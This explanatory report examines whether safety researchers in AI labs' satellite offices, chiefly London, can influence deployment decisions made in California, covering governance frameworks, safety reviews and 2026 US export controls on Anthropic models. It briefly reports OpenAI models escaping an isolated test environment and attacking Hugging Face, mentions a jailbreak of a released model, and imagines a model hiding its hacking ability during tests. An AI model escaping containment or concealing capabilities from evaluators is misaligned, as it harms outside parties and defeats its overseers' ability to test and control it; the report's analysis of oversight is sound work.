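# Whether safety researchers in satellite lab offices can influence deployment decisions made elsewhere

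## Where do AI labs keep their safety researchers, and what would influence mean?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build Claude, GPT and Gemini, which are among the most capable AI models in the world. All three employ safety researchers, who test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended and build protections against misuse. Many of these researchers work in London, while the people who approve a model's release work mostly in California, eight time zones away.

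Headquarters is where the executives and board with the final say over deployment work. A satellite office is an office in a different country from them. A deployment decision is a decision to put a model into use, including with what safeguards and for whom. Whether a satellite office can change such a decision depends first on who works there and what they work on.

### Offices and headcounts

Anthropic has released the most detail. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed in October 2026, lists its principal executive offices in San Francisco. Its London office dates from 2023. TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion* cites a LinkedIn post by Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and northern Europe, as saying that more than 200 people worked in London by April 2026, around 60 of them AI safety researchers. IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) describes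 the same 60 only as "AI researchers", and if that version is right, the safety group could be much smaller. TahawulTech's version names its source, which is a point in its favour. But neither outlet defined the category, and the line between safety research and other research is loose at a company where one team may work on both.

In the same month, Anthropic leased 158,000 square feet near Euston station for about 800 people, and CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026) judged the space substantially larger than 800 people need. Office size is a poor guide to the number of safety staff, though. In arguing publicly for the expansion, White relied heavily on demand from European businesses, but also promised closer work with the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The company's second city is New York, not London. Anthropic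 planned in July to double its New York staff to 1,000, according to the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*.

OpenAI opened its London office, its first outside the United States, in mid-2023, according to ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’*. In February 2026 it had about 30 researchers of all kinds there and announced that London would become its largest research hub outside San Francisco. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* quotes the statement most important for safety work, that researchers in London would "own key components of OpenAI's frontier model development". The company then named data, evaluation, alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) and reliability. By April it had around 200 staff in London, but that number includes customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's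 *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. The new office will have room for 544 people.

Google DeepMind is much larger in Britain than either, with around 2,000 UK staff according to Tech.eu. That figure covers all roles, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 60 as a measure of safety research.

All these counts will soon be out of date. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*).

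There is less evidence of safety work outside London. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a Milan office, its sixth in Europe after London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich (Anthropic, 2026). It describes Paris and Munich as hubs for commercial growth, policy and partnerships, and Zurich as "research-focused". The Zurich office is growing, and the company has taken space there for about 150 workplaces, according to a Tages-Anzeiger story that FinanzNachrichten summarised in *Presse* (2026). But the research there is mostly about building models. Anthropic's recruitment notice *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training* describes a Zurich team that works chiefly on multimodal abilities, meaning the handling of images and other material besides text. OpenAI's Zurich office has a similar focus, since three multimodal researchers from Google DeepMind set it up, according to the regional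 development agency Greater Zurich Area. In October 2026, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed an agreement with the government on AI safety and model evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, noted that the company gave no headcount.

So for Anthropic and OpenAI, "safety researchers in satellite offices" means, on the public record, mainly people in London.

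### An outpost, or a lab with a parent

Safety researchers in London work under two different arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI have satellite offices there. Each company has its chief executive, its board and most of its senior staff in San Francisco, so a London researcher who wants to change a release has to persuade someone on the other side of the Atlantic.

Google DeepMind has its head office in London, where its chief executive and much of its leadership are based, so a safety researcher there can raise a concern with the lab's leaders without travelling overseas. But the lab belongs to Google, which has its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and puts Gemini into products the lab does not run, such as its search engine. Decisions about those products may therefore be made at Google's headquarters, far from the lab's leaders as well as its researchers.

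Geography also determines which country's law applies. The home country is where the company has its headquarters, in these cases the United States, and the host country is where it has the satellite office. New York is as awkward for a quick meeting with San Francisco as many foreign cities are, but a researcher there works under the same national law as the executives, unlike a researcher in London. American export law can restrict what a company sends to staff abroad. It also applies to some staff in the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export, known as a deemed export. Moving a British researcher to California would therefore not necessarily avoid the restrictions.

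### The points at which a researcher can affect a model

A model passes through several stages on its way into use, and the chances to intervene differ at each.

Researchers can first influence a model during training. In pre-training, the model learns from a large body of text and other data. In post-training, engineers train it to follow some instructions and refuse others. Satellite staff do this work on models that customers use. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, an advertisement for a London job, offers the chance to train base models "through the complete post-training stack" and deliver the finished versions of Claude. The methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to steer the model, and Constitutional AI, which partly replaces those ratings with a written set of principles. A researcher in this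 position can make a model safer without needing permission to delay its release.

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. An evaluator decides what to look for, how hard to push the model, and how alarming the result is. Each of those judgments can affect what executives believe about the model when they consider approving it. OpenAI lists evaluation among the work its London office will own.

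Deployment can also be internal, meaning that the company's own staff or systems use a model before or without its public release. A model that writes code inside the company may have access to valuable systems for weeks before any customer sees it, and there may be no launch date to prompt a discussion. An evaluator whose deadline is the public release can be too late for this stage altogether. Internal deployment is easy to overlook, and OpenAI does not mention it in its sentence about London.

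The day-to-day work of satellite staff comes closest to a deployment decision when they help choose safeguards. A common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller program that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Making it stricter catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's homework questions. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety*, a job notice for a London post, lists measuring this trade-off, improving the classifiers and building "executive decision frameworks" among the duties, and promises analysis that "directly informs critical decisions". Job notices flatter the role, and staff can inform a decision without changing it, but this is still reasonable evidence that OpenAI wants people in London to produce material its executives will use.

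A lab has many options between keeping a model internal and releasing it to everyone. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, to a small group of organisations under a controlled-access programme, then extended access to British banks. A safety researcher may find it easier to persuade a lab to narrow a release than to refuse it.

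The last stage is withdrawal, when a company takes back a model or restricts what it can do after release. By then customers have built things on it, so acting is more disruptive, but the researcher has evidence from real use rather than a forecast. London staff have some part in this stage too. The OpenAI post covers monitoring for abuse across its products, and Anthropic warns applicants for its post-training job that they may have to respond to incidents at short notice, including on weekends.

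A company's safety framework is its published set of rules for assessing severe risks and approving development or deployment, and it describes how several of these stages should go. The people who sign off under those rules may not be the people who do the work.

### A test for influence

London researchers do work that bears on deployment, but that work alone doesn't show they have influence. Influence means that headquarters decides something differently than it would have without the unit's input.

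A satellite office influenced a deployment decision if headquarters would have decided differently without the office's contribution, with the model, the launch plan, the competitors and everyone else's advice unchanged. By this counterfactual test, even very good work had no influence on a decision that headquarters would have made anyway.

Influence in this sense is different from ownership. A London team that owns a set of evaluations may choose the tests, run them and write up the results, but leaders at headquarters may read the results and launch anyway. In its February announcement, OpenAI promised London a share of the work but did not mention a share in approving releases. Ownership can lead to influence, most obviously where nobody in California could do the same test in time, but that has to be shown case by case.

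Subsidiary autonomy is the extent to which a foreign unit decides its own affairs without headquarters' approval, which is different from influence over decisions made elsewhere. A research group in Zurich might choose its own topics and make its own hires for years without ever altering a launch, while a team in London that takes daily instructions from San Francisco might stop one with a single message.

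Researchers can also influence a decision without having the right to make it. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, and satellite researchers may have none. Real authority is effective control of a decision, and an adviser can have it if their advice is usually followed. If an executive in San Francisco signs whatever a trusted evaluator in London recommends, the executive has formal authority, but the evaluator has much of the real authority.

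Suppose an evaluator in the London office of a Californian company is running final checks on a model ten days before its public launch. She finds that, with some patient prompting, the model can autonomously break into a type of record system that many hospitals use, which earlier tests missed. That evening she sends a write-up to San Francisco.

The researcher has influenced the deployment decision if headquarters delays the launch by three weeks so that engineers can retrain the model. She has also influenced it if headquarters keeps the date but adds a classifier that blocks this kind of attack, or releases the model at first only to security firms that the company has vetted. With ten days left, the second and third outcomes are probably more likely, since retraining takes time and a list of permitted customers can change in an afternoon. They count as fully as a delay because a deployment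 decision includes the safeguards and the users, and in each case the company changed the deployment because of what she found.

Suppose the model launches on the planned day, to the planned users, with the planned safeguards, and the researcher's finding appears as a paragraph in the system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's tests and risks. She has not influenced the deployment decision, because the launch would have been the same without her finding. The paragraph may still be useful to hospitals, and it may embarrass the company later. A respectful meeting about her results is not influence either if the launch stays the same. She might then use an escalation channel, a route for taking a concern past her manager, inside or outside the company. That would also count as influence only if it changed the launch.

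Influence is harder to judge in some versions of the story. If a team in San Francisco had found the same flaw the day before and had already ordered the classifier, her report changed nothing, though the company was wise to have two teams looking. If headquarters repeats her test, finds that she made a mistake and launches on time, she had no influence, but the process worked well. An evaluator can also bring a launch forward by showing that the model lacks a feared ability. The most effective researcher may leave no record of a dispute, because product managers who expect her to object add the safeguard before she has seen the model. She has still influenced the decision, since they would not have added it without her.

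Outsiders can rarely make this comparison properly because they see the launch but not the plan it replaced. City AM, for instance, did not report whose advice led to the restricted release of Mythos. The release shows that Anthropic will limit access to a model, but not whether anyone in London influenced the decision. Better evidence would be a launch plan dated before a researcher's warning, the warning itself, and a changed plan dated after it, along with some reason to think that nobody else had raised the same concern.

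## Who decides whether a model is released?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, executives decide, and a board committee can stop them. At Google DeepMind, outsiders cannot tell which body makes the final decision. The labs' safety frameworks assign roles in these decisions by job and almost never by location. A researcher in London therefore has the same formal standing as a colleague of equal rank in San Francisco, but formally both can do little more than supply evidence and comments.

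### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's approval procedure centres on the Risk Report, which describes the dangers of the company's models, the protections in place and the reasons for going ahead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, explains how the company writes and approves these reports.

Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write a draft report. The company then asks staff for comments, especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and it usually asks trusted outsiders too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans for development or deployment.

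After approving a report, they must promptly inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. The board and the trust receive the decision, the report and the internal comments, but they don't normally have to approve anything. A London researcher's written criticism should therefore reach the board even if the chief executive rejected it, though probably too late to change the decision.

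The rule is stricter when Anthropic's case relies heavily on what its competitors are doing. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk on the world, but that its new model adds little because rivals have already released something similar. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The extra check is sensible because every company can make the same argument at once by pointing to the others. But someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and interpreting the policy is one of the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties.

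Since April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). Reviewers publish their comments, so a poor decision could become embarrassing. However, Anthropic asks for the comments within 30 days of reviewers receiving the report and does not yet require them before the board and trust see the report. A review on that schedule is more likely to affect the next release than the current one.

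Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the most useful person for a researcher to reach. This officer approves relevant deployment decisions, checks major contracts against the Responsible Scaling Policy and oversees whether safety work has enough resources. Anthropic describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and does not require them to work in San Francisco. The company could appoint someone in London, which might increase its researchers' influence there more than the new building near Euston.

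The procedure also doesn't require drafters or commenters to work in a particular office. Location therefore doesn't formally exclude London staff, but nobody is obliged to ask them in particular. A lead author who gathered thorough comments only from colleagues in their own office could reasonably claim to have followed the policy.

### Releases between reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model, so many launches will fall between reports. The company promises to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but only for three kinds of risk: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions in ways that could do grave damage.

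The timing is looser for internal deployment. Once Anthropic determines that a model its staff are using could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company made any such deployment decision not covered in an earlier report, and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Some of this review happens after deployment, so a researcher who objects may have no chance to comment beforehand, but can get the company to explain the decision later.

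Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions listed the controls that each level of capability would require. Anthropic came to regard such lists as too rigid for future models, and now focuses on the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about risk. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identified flexibility as the new version's basic design principle and argued that the change broke promises people had relied on.

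That change probably hurts people who work far from headquarters. Under the old system, a researcher in London could nearly make her case by pointing to a threshold and a missing safeguard. Now she has to win an argument about the overall level of risk, which is easier for someone in the room when executives discuss it. Flexibility does help her in one way. In April, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one, so the lack of a requirement is not a complete answer to a warning.

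### The London evaluator at Anthropic

Suppose the evaluator who found that a model could break into hospital record systems works for Anthropic. She has ten days until launch.

A safety researcher in a satellite office can contribute if the company is finishing a Risk Report. If she is one of the experts drafting it, her test becomes part of the evidence on the model's capabilities. Otherwise, she can send her result as a comment, which should go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer with the report.

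More likely, no report is due. Her finding might not trigger a separate analysis either, because hacking at a user's instruction is not one of the three listed risks. Anthropic can include other threats in its assessments, but she cannot require it to. Her best hope is then the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has the power to approve deployment decisions. She should get her result to that officer, or to someone the officer trusts, with a specific request, such as a new classifier or a narrower first release.

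Some of Anthropic's other promises could help her. The company has committed to keep its safeguards in line with the description in its last Risk Report, or else to track and report noteworthy changes. If that report described the classifiers as effective against attacks like hers, she can show that this is no longer true. If a competitor has a much better defence that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, she can cite the promise to make "a significant effort" to match it. That promise does not commit Anthropic to a delay, so it gives her a stronger case for requesting a classifier than for requesting three more weeks.

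Decision-makers in San Francisco might reply that rival models can already break into the same hospitals. This sounds like a marginal risk argument, so the researcher could ask whether the board and the trust should approve the launch. She would probably fail, because the approval rule applies to Risk Reports, and only where Anthropic has judged the risk from the whole industry to be high. One vulnerable type of hospital software is unlikely to meet that standard.

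If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read an evaluator's result and launch the model anyway, she has no vote to stop them. She can report a suspected breach of the policy, but overruling her is not a breach.

An evaluator in San Francisco would have the same rights as one in London, and no veto either. The practical difference is the time zone. If the London evaluator emails her report at seven in the evening, it arrives at eleven in the morning in California. Her colleagues there could discuss it all afternoon, misunderstand an important detail and settle the matter before she wakes up.

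### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board committee

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more explicitly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the level and type of safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group has no formal authority over a launch, so its influence depends on how often leadership accepts its advice, which OpenAI does not publish.

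The framework also limits what leadership can do without breaking the company's own rules. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the promise also covers development. What happens to a model therefore depends largely on whether it is judged to have crossed a threshold. That judgment depends heavily on test results, so an evaluator in London who produces the decisive result could constrain executives elsewhere.

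The board committee has more power than the 2025 framework describes. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, and the committee became part of the board of the nonprofit that oversees the corporation. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware allow the committee to require safeguards and to halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that has criticised the restructuring. The group also pointed out that OpenAI had not updated the framework to include these powers.

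The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is stronger evidence than a written procedure because it concerns actual releases and he gave it in court. It shows that people outside OpenAI's management can change a launch date, but not which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or where the concerns came from. The informal delays may be more relevant to satellite researchers than the two formal ones, because when a committee asks for more data, the person who runs the tests could be in London. A London evaluator might even have prompted the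 request by pointing out a gap, though there is no public evidence of this.

Kolter also works outside California, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Someone with the right to delay a model can evidently do so far from headquarters.

However, the committee can act only on the information it receives. All its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter was also the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, so the other directors were overseeing a business they also helped to run.

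An incident in the summer of 2026 showed that important decisions can be made below the committee's level. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After an internal server crashed on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. These decisions were about whether to keep testing an unreleased model, so a committee waiting for a launch review would have missed them.

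### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson told TNW, a technology news site, that the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the denial and the site's admission that it should have asked for comment before publishing.

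The two accounts differ less than their headlines. TNW noted that OpenAI did not dispute that responsibility was divided among senior staff by subject. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

The new arrangement could help a satellite researcher whose finding fits one subject. A London biologist can take a result to the person responsible for biological risk, who may sit close to the engineers able to fix the problem. TNW presented this as the best argument for the change, since a central risk team can end up filing warnings and forgetting them. But the researcher has to know whom to contact, and a finding that spans several subjects is harder to place. For example, a model that hides its hacking ability during tests could be treated as a cybersecurity problem or an alignment problem. Colleagues at headquarters can settle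 this over lunch, while someone in London may send the finding to the wrong person and lose two days.

OpenAI did slow down soon afterwards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any of the company's models.

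The Astra case is evidence that test results can change what executives do, since the evidence about the threshold came before the slowdown. It is weaker evidence that researchers in London can influence those decisions, because OpenAI has not identified who produced the evidence or who made the decision. The Hugging Face attack was also a public embarrassment, which may have influenced executives more than any evaluation did.

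Astra also exposed a gap in the rules. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for Critical models to its framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that Astra reached it before the safeguards were added and that the company was improvising. Without a written standard, whoever happens to be involved decides what counts as enough protection.

### OpenAI's new reviews, and a role for Ireland

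In November, OpenAI added earlier points at which someone could object. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

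The review before internal deployment is the most valuable addition. Once a model leaves its isolated research environment, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and staff messages on Slack. OpenAI now tests the model's alignment and how easily other systems can monitor it before this happens. In February, OpenAI promised its London office work that included alignment and evaluation. London researchers may therefore supply some of the evidence for the review before the model can do damage inside the company, though OpenAI has not promised them a place among the reviewers.

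After an incident, any OpenAI employee has an explicit right to propose that the company disclose it publicly, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree, 日本時事新聞 reported. The threat of disclosure might make managers more careful before the next launch.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Aviation, nuclear power and other industries already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Written arguments help researchers in satellite offices, because someone in London can check a document as well as anyone in San Francisco but cannot check a conversation she did not hear. However, OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an "aspirational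 north star", so these researchers cannot yet count on having one to check.

OpenAI's Irish office is the only foreign office with a formal role in the company's rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, makes OpenAI Ireland Limited the provider of its most advanced models in the EU. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk, meaning severe and large-scale harm, "for EU purposes". The document does not give that board an explicit right to veto a launch. The arrangement rests on EU law, which no longer applies in Britain, so it gives researchers in London no influence unless someone in Ireland asks for their advice.

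The same document lists who can propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and a handful of senior officers, including the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness. A London researcher who thinks a test or threshold is wrong has to persuade one of them to propose a change. After Scandinaro's move, it is unclear who, if anyone, is head of preparedness.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

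Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached one of these levels for misuse could go on general release only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The examples given were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council.

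The examples left open which council would decide in a given case. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index that it was unclear which internal body makes the decision. This does not prove that staff are confused, because a company can have a clear internal rule that it does not publish. A London researcher may know several members of the lab's own councils and work in the same building as them, but if a Google council decides, she may have to persuade people in California who answer to a different part of the business.

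Meta, based in Menlo Park, California, was a little clearer about who decides. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, research and product teams reviewed the remaining risks, and a leadership team could then approve the release, require more safeguards or ask for more testing. A researcher abroad could contribute to the review, but the framework did not reserve a place for any foreign office.

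### What the White House accord would add

The US government has asked for further checks inside the companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may begin work before they know exactly what to audit.

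Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have many safety staff, so another safety team will make little difference unless it has a right that existing staff lack, such as seeing every deployment decision before it becomes final. Its location will matter too. If a company puts the new team in California, researchers in London will have one more group there to persuade.

Outside auditors could be more useful to researchers in satellite offices. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review about once a year, but that review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether it made good decisions. An auditor under the accord could check when the London office sent a warning, whether the chief executive saw the original or a summary, and what changed in the launch plan afterwards. But auditors usually check decisions without making them, so the same executives would probably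 keep the power to launch.

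## Can researchers abroad see and test the models they are asked to judge?

At least some researchers abroad can. Anthropic recruits people in London to train new versions of Claude, a job that requires access to unreleased models. But researchers abroad keep their access only as long as the company's internal rules and American export law allow it. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all its foreign employees from its two newest models, and the company had to comply that evening.

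Access to the model matters because an evaluator's influence depends on evidence. In the hospital example, the London evaluator found the flaw by running the model. If engineers in San Francisco then add a classifier, she has to attack the model again to find out whether the classifier works.

A researcher abroad may need several kinds of access. She can use the customers' version of a model to find out what the public could make it do, and a version without safeguards to find out what becomes possible once someone gets round them. Access to the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, lets her study its internal workings or retrain it. She can learn from the full risk assessment which tests the executives are relying on. Without any of these, she can still criticise the reasoning in a public document, but executives can fairly reply that she hasn't seen the evidence.

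Evaluators will probably need more access over time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that evaluators need deeper access to find jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) in more sophisticated models. RUSI was discussing outside evaluators, but a company's own staff face the same problem.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two are the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards against uses such as hacking, and gave a smaller group Mythos, which has some of those safeguards lifted.

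*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable and that Amazon's chief executive told US officials about it. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

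On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers but kept its other models available.

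After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He gave Anthropic's own foreign employees the same permission. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Anthropic's foreign safety staff could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, whose safeguards had started the dispute.

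The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable returned with new classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic temporarily sent some routine coding requests to an older model, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### The law behind the letter

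The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, can send a single company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented. Earlier letters typically concerned particular buyers, whereas this one covered every foreigner in the world.

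Lutnick relied partly on a rule that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials review applications under this rule with a presumption of denial. Anthropic could apply to restore its London staff's access, but it had little reason to expect quick approval. Foreign staff eventually regained access because Lutnick changed the order.

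The order covered several kinds of transfer. An export sends something out of the United States, for example by copying a model's weights to a server in London. A deemed export is a release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A re-export sends something from one foreign country to another, such as from London to Zurich. If the London office releases American technology to a French colleague, the Bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) treats this as a deemed re-export to France. The order also covered transfers within a single foreign country, so Anthropic could not avoid it by moving a copy between two British data centres.

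### Three employees

Consider three Anthropic employees on the morning of 13 June.

The order applied to a British researcher in London both because she was a foreign person and because she was outside the United States. Either reason alone would have been enough.

An American researcher in London is a harder case. His nationality was no obstacle, but Lutnick had also restricted exports to any destination, and sending the weights to London is an export even if an American receives them. If the researcher only sent prompts from London to a model running on American servers, whether the restriction applied depends on whether remote use counts as an export. Lutnick seems to have assumed that it does. Anthropic's public summary mentioned only foreign nationals, which suggests that the American could have continued, though a cautious company lawyer would probably have told him to stop.

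The second letter exempted Anthropic's "foreign national employees", and he was not one. Read literally, it let his British colleagues in the same office return to Mythos 5 on 26 June but still required him to have a licence, unless the list of approved organisations included Anthropic itself. The Commerce Department is very unlikely to have intended this, but it shows how poorly a rule based on nationality fits an office abroad.

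The order covered a British researcher in San Francisco on a work visa because of her nationality, although she worked in the same building as the executives. She would have been exempt from it with a green card, which can take years to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* guidance exempts permanent residents and naturalised citizens.

### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers doubted that the order was valid for people who only used the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a release of technology, and that someone who queries a model never sees its weights or source code. The government had long taken a similar view of other software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have relied on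 when letting foreigners use cloud software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department clearly had that power.

A foreign lab can copy much of a model's knowledge by asking it an enormous number of questions and training its own model on the answers. The department could cite this risk in response, and it is real with millions of anonymous users, but it is a poor reason to deny access to a safety researcher whose employer can read everything she types.

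The legal objections are weaker for employees who handle the weights. Harvard Law Review's argument expressly excludes these employees, because access to weights probably counts as a release of technology. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, likewise considered weights the clearest fit for export law. A court could therefore strike down a ban on foreign customers but uphold a narrower ban on the London researchers who study a model's internal workings. An evaluator who only sends prompts would have a better case against a ban.

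A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order. The withdrawal applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the government could send a similar letter about a future model from any lab.

### What could London's safety staff still do?

There is no public account of what Anthropic's safety researchers in London did during those eighteen days. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reported that the company stopped its foreign employees from using either model. Anthropic's statement did not mention the London office or any exception for safety work.

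London staff could keep working on older models. They could probably also design tests for American colleagues to run, since the order restricted the models and not ideas for attacking them. It is less clear whether they could read the results. Just Security's contributors argue that a model's answers can sometimes count as controlled technology themselves, and a log of successful hacking attempts is an obvious candidate. Some work on other models may have stopped too. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that internal tools and automated agents may send requests to a restricted model without the user noticing. If a London team used Mythos to grade another model's answers, it would have needed a new grader.

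Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. Albergotti (2026) noted in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that foreign nationals are a large part of the workforce. Still, Anthropic had new classifiers ready by 30 June, even though its foreign staff officially had no access to Fable throughout the period. The repair was evidently possible without them. It might have been faster or better with them, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing who did the work.

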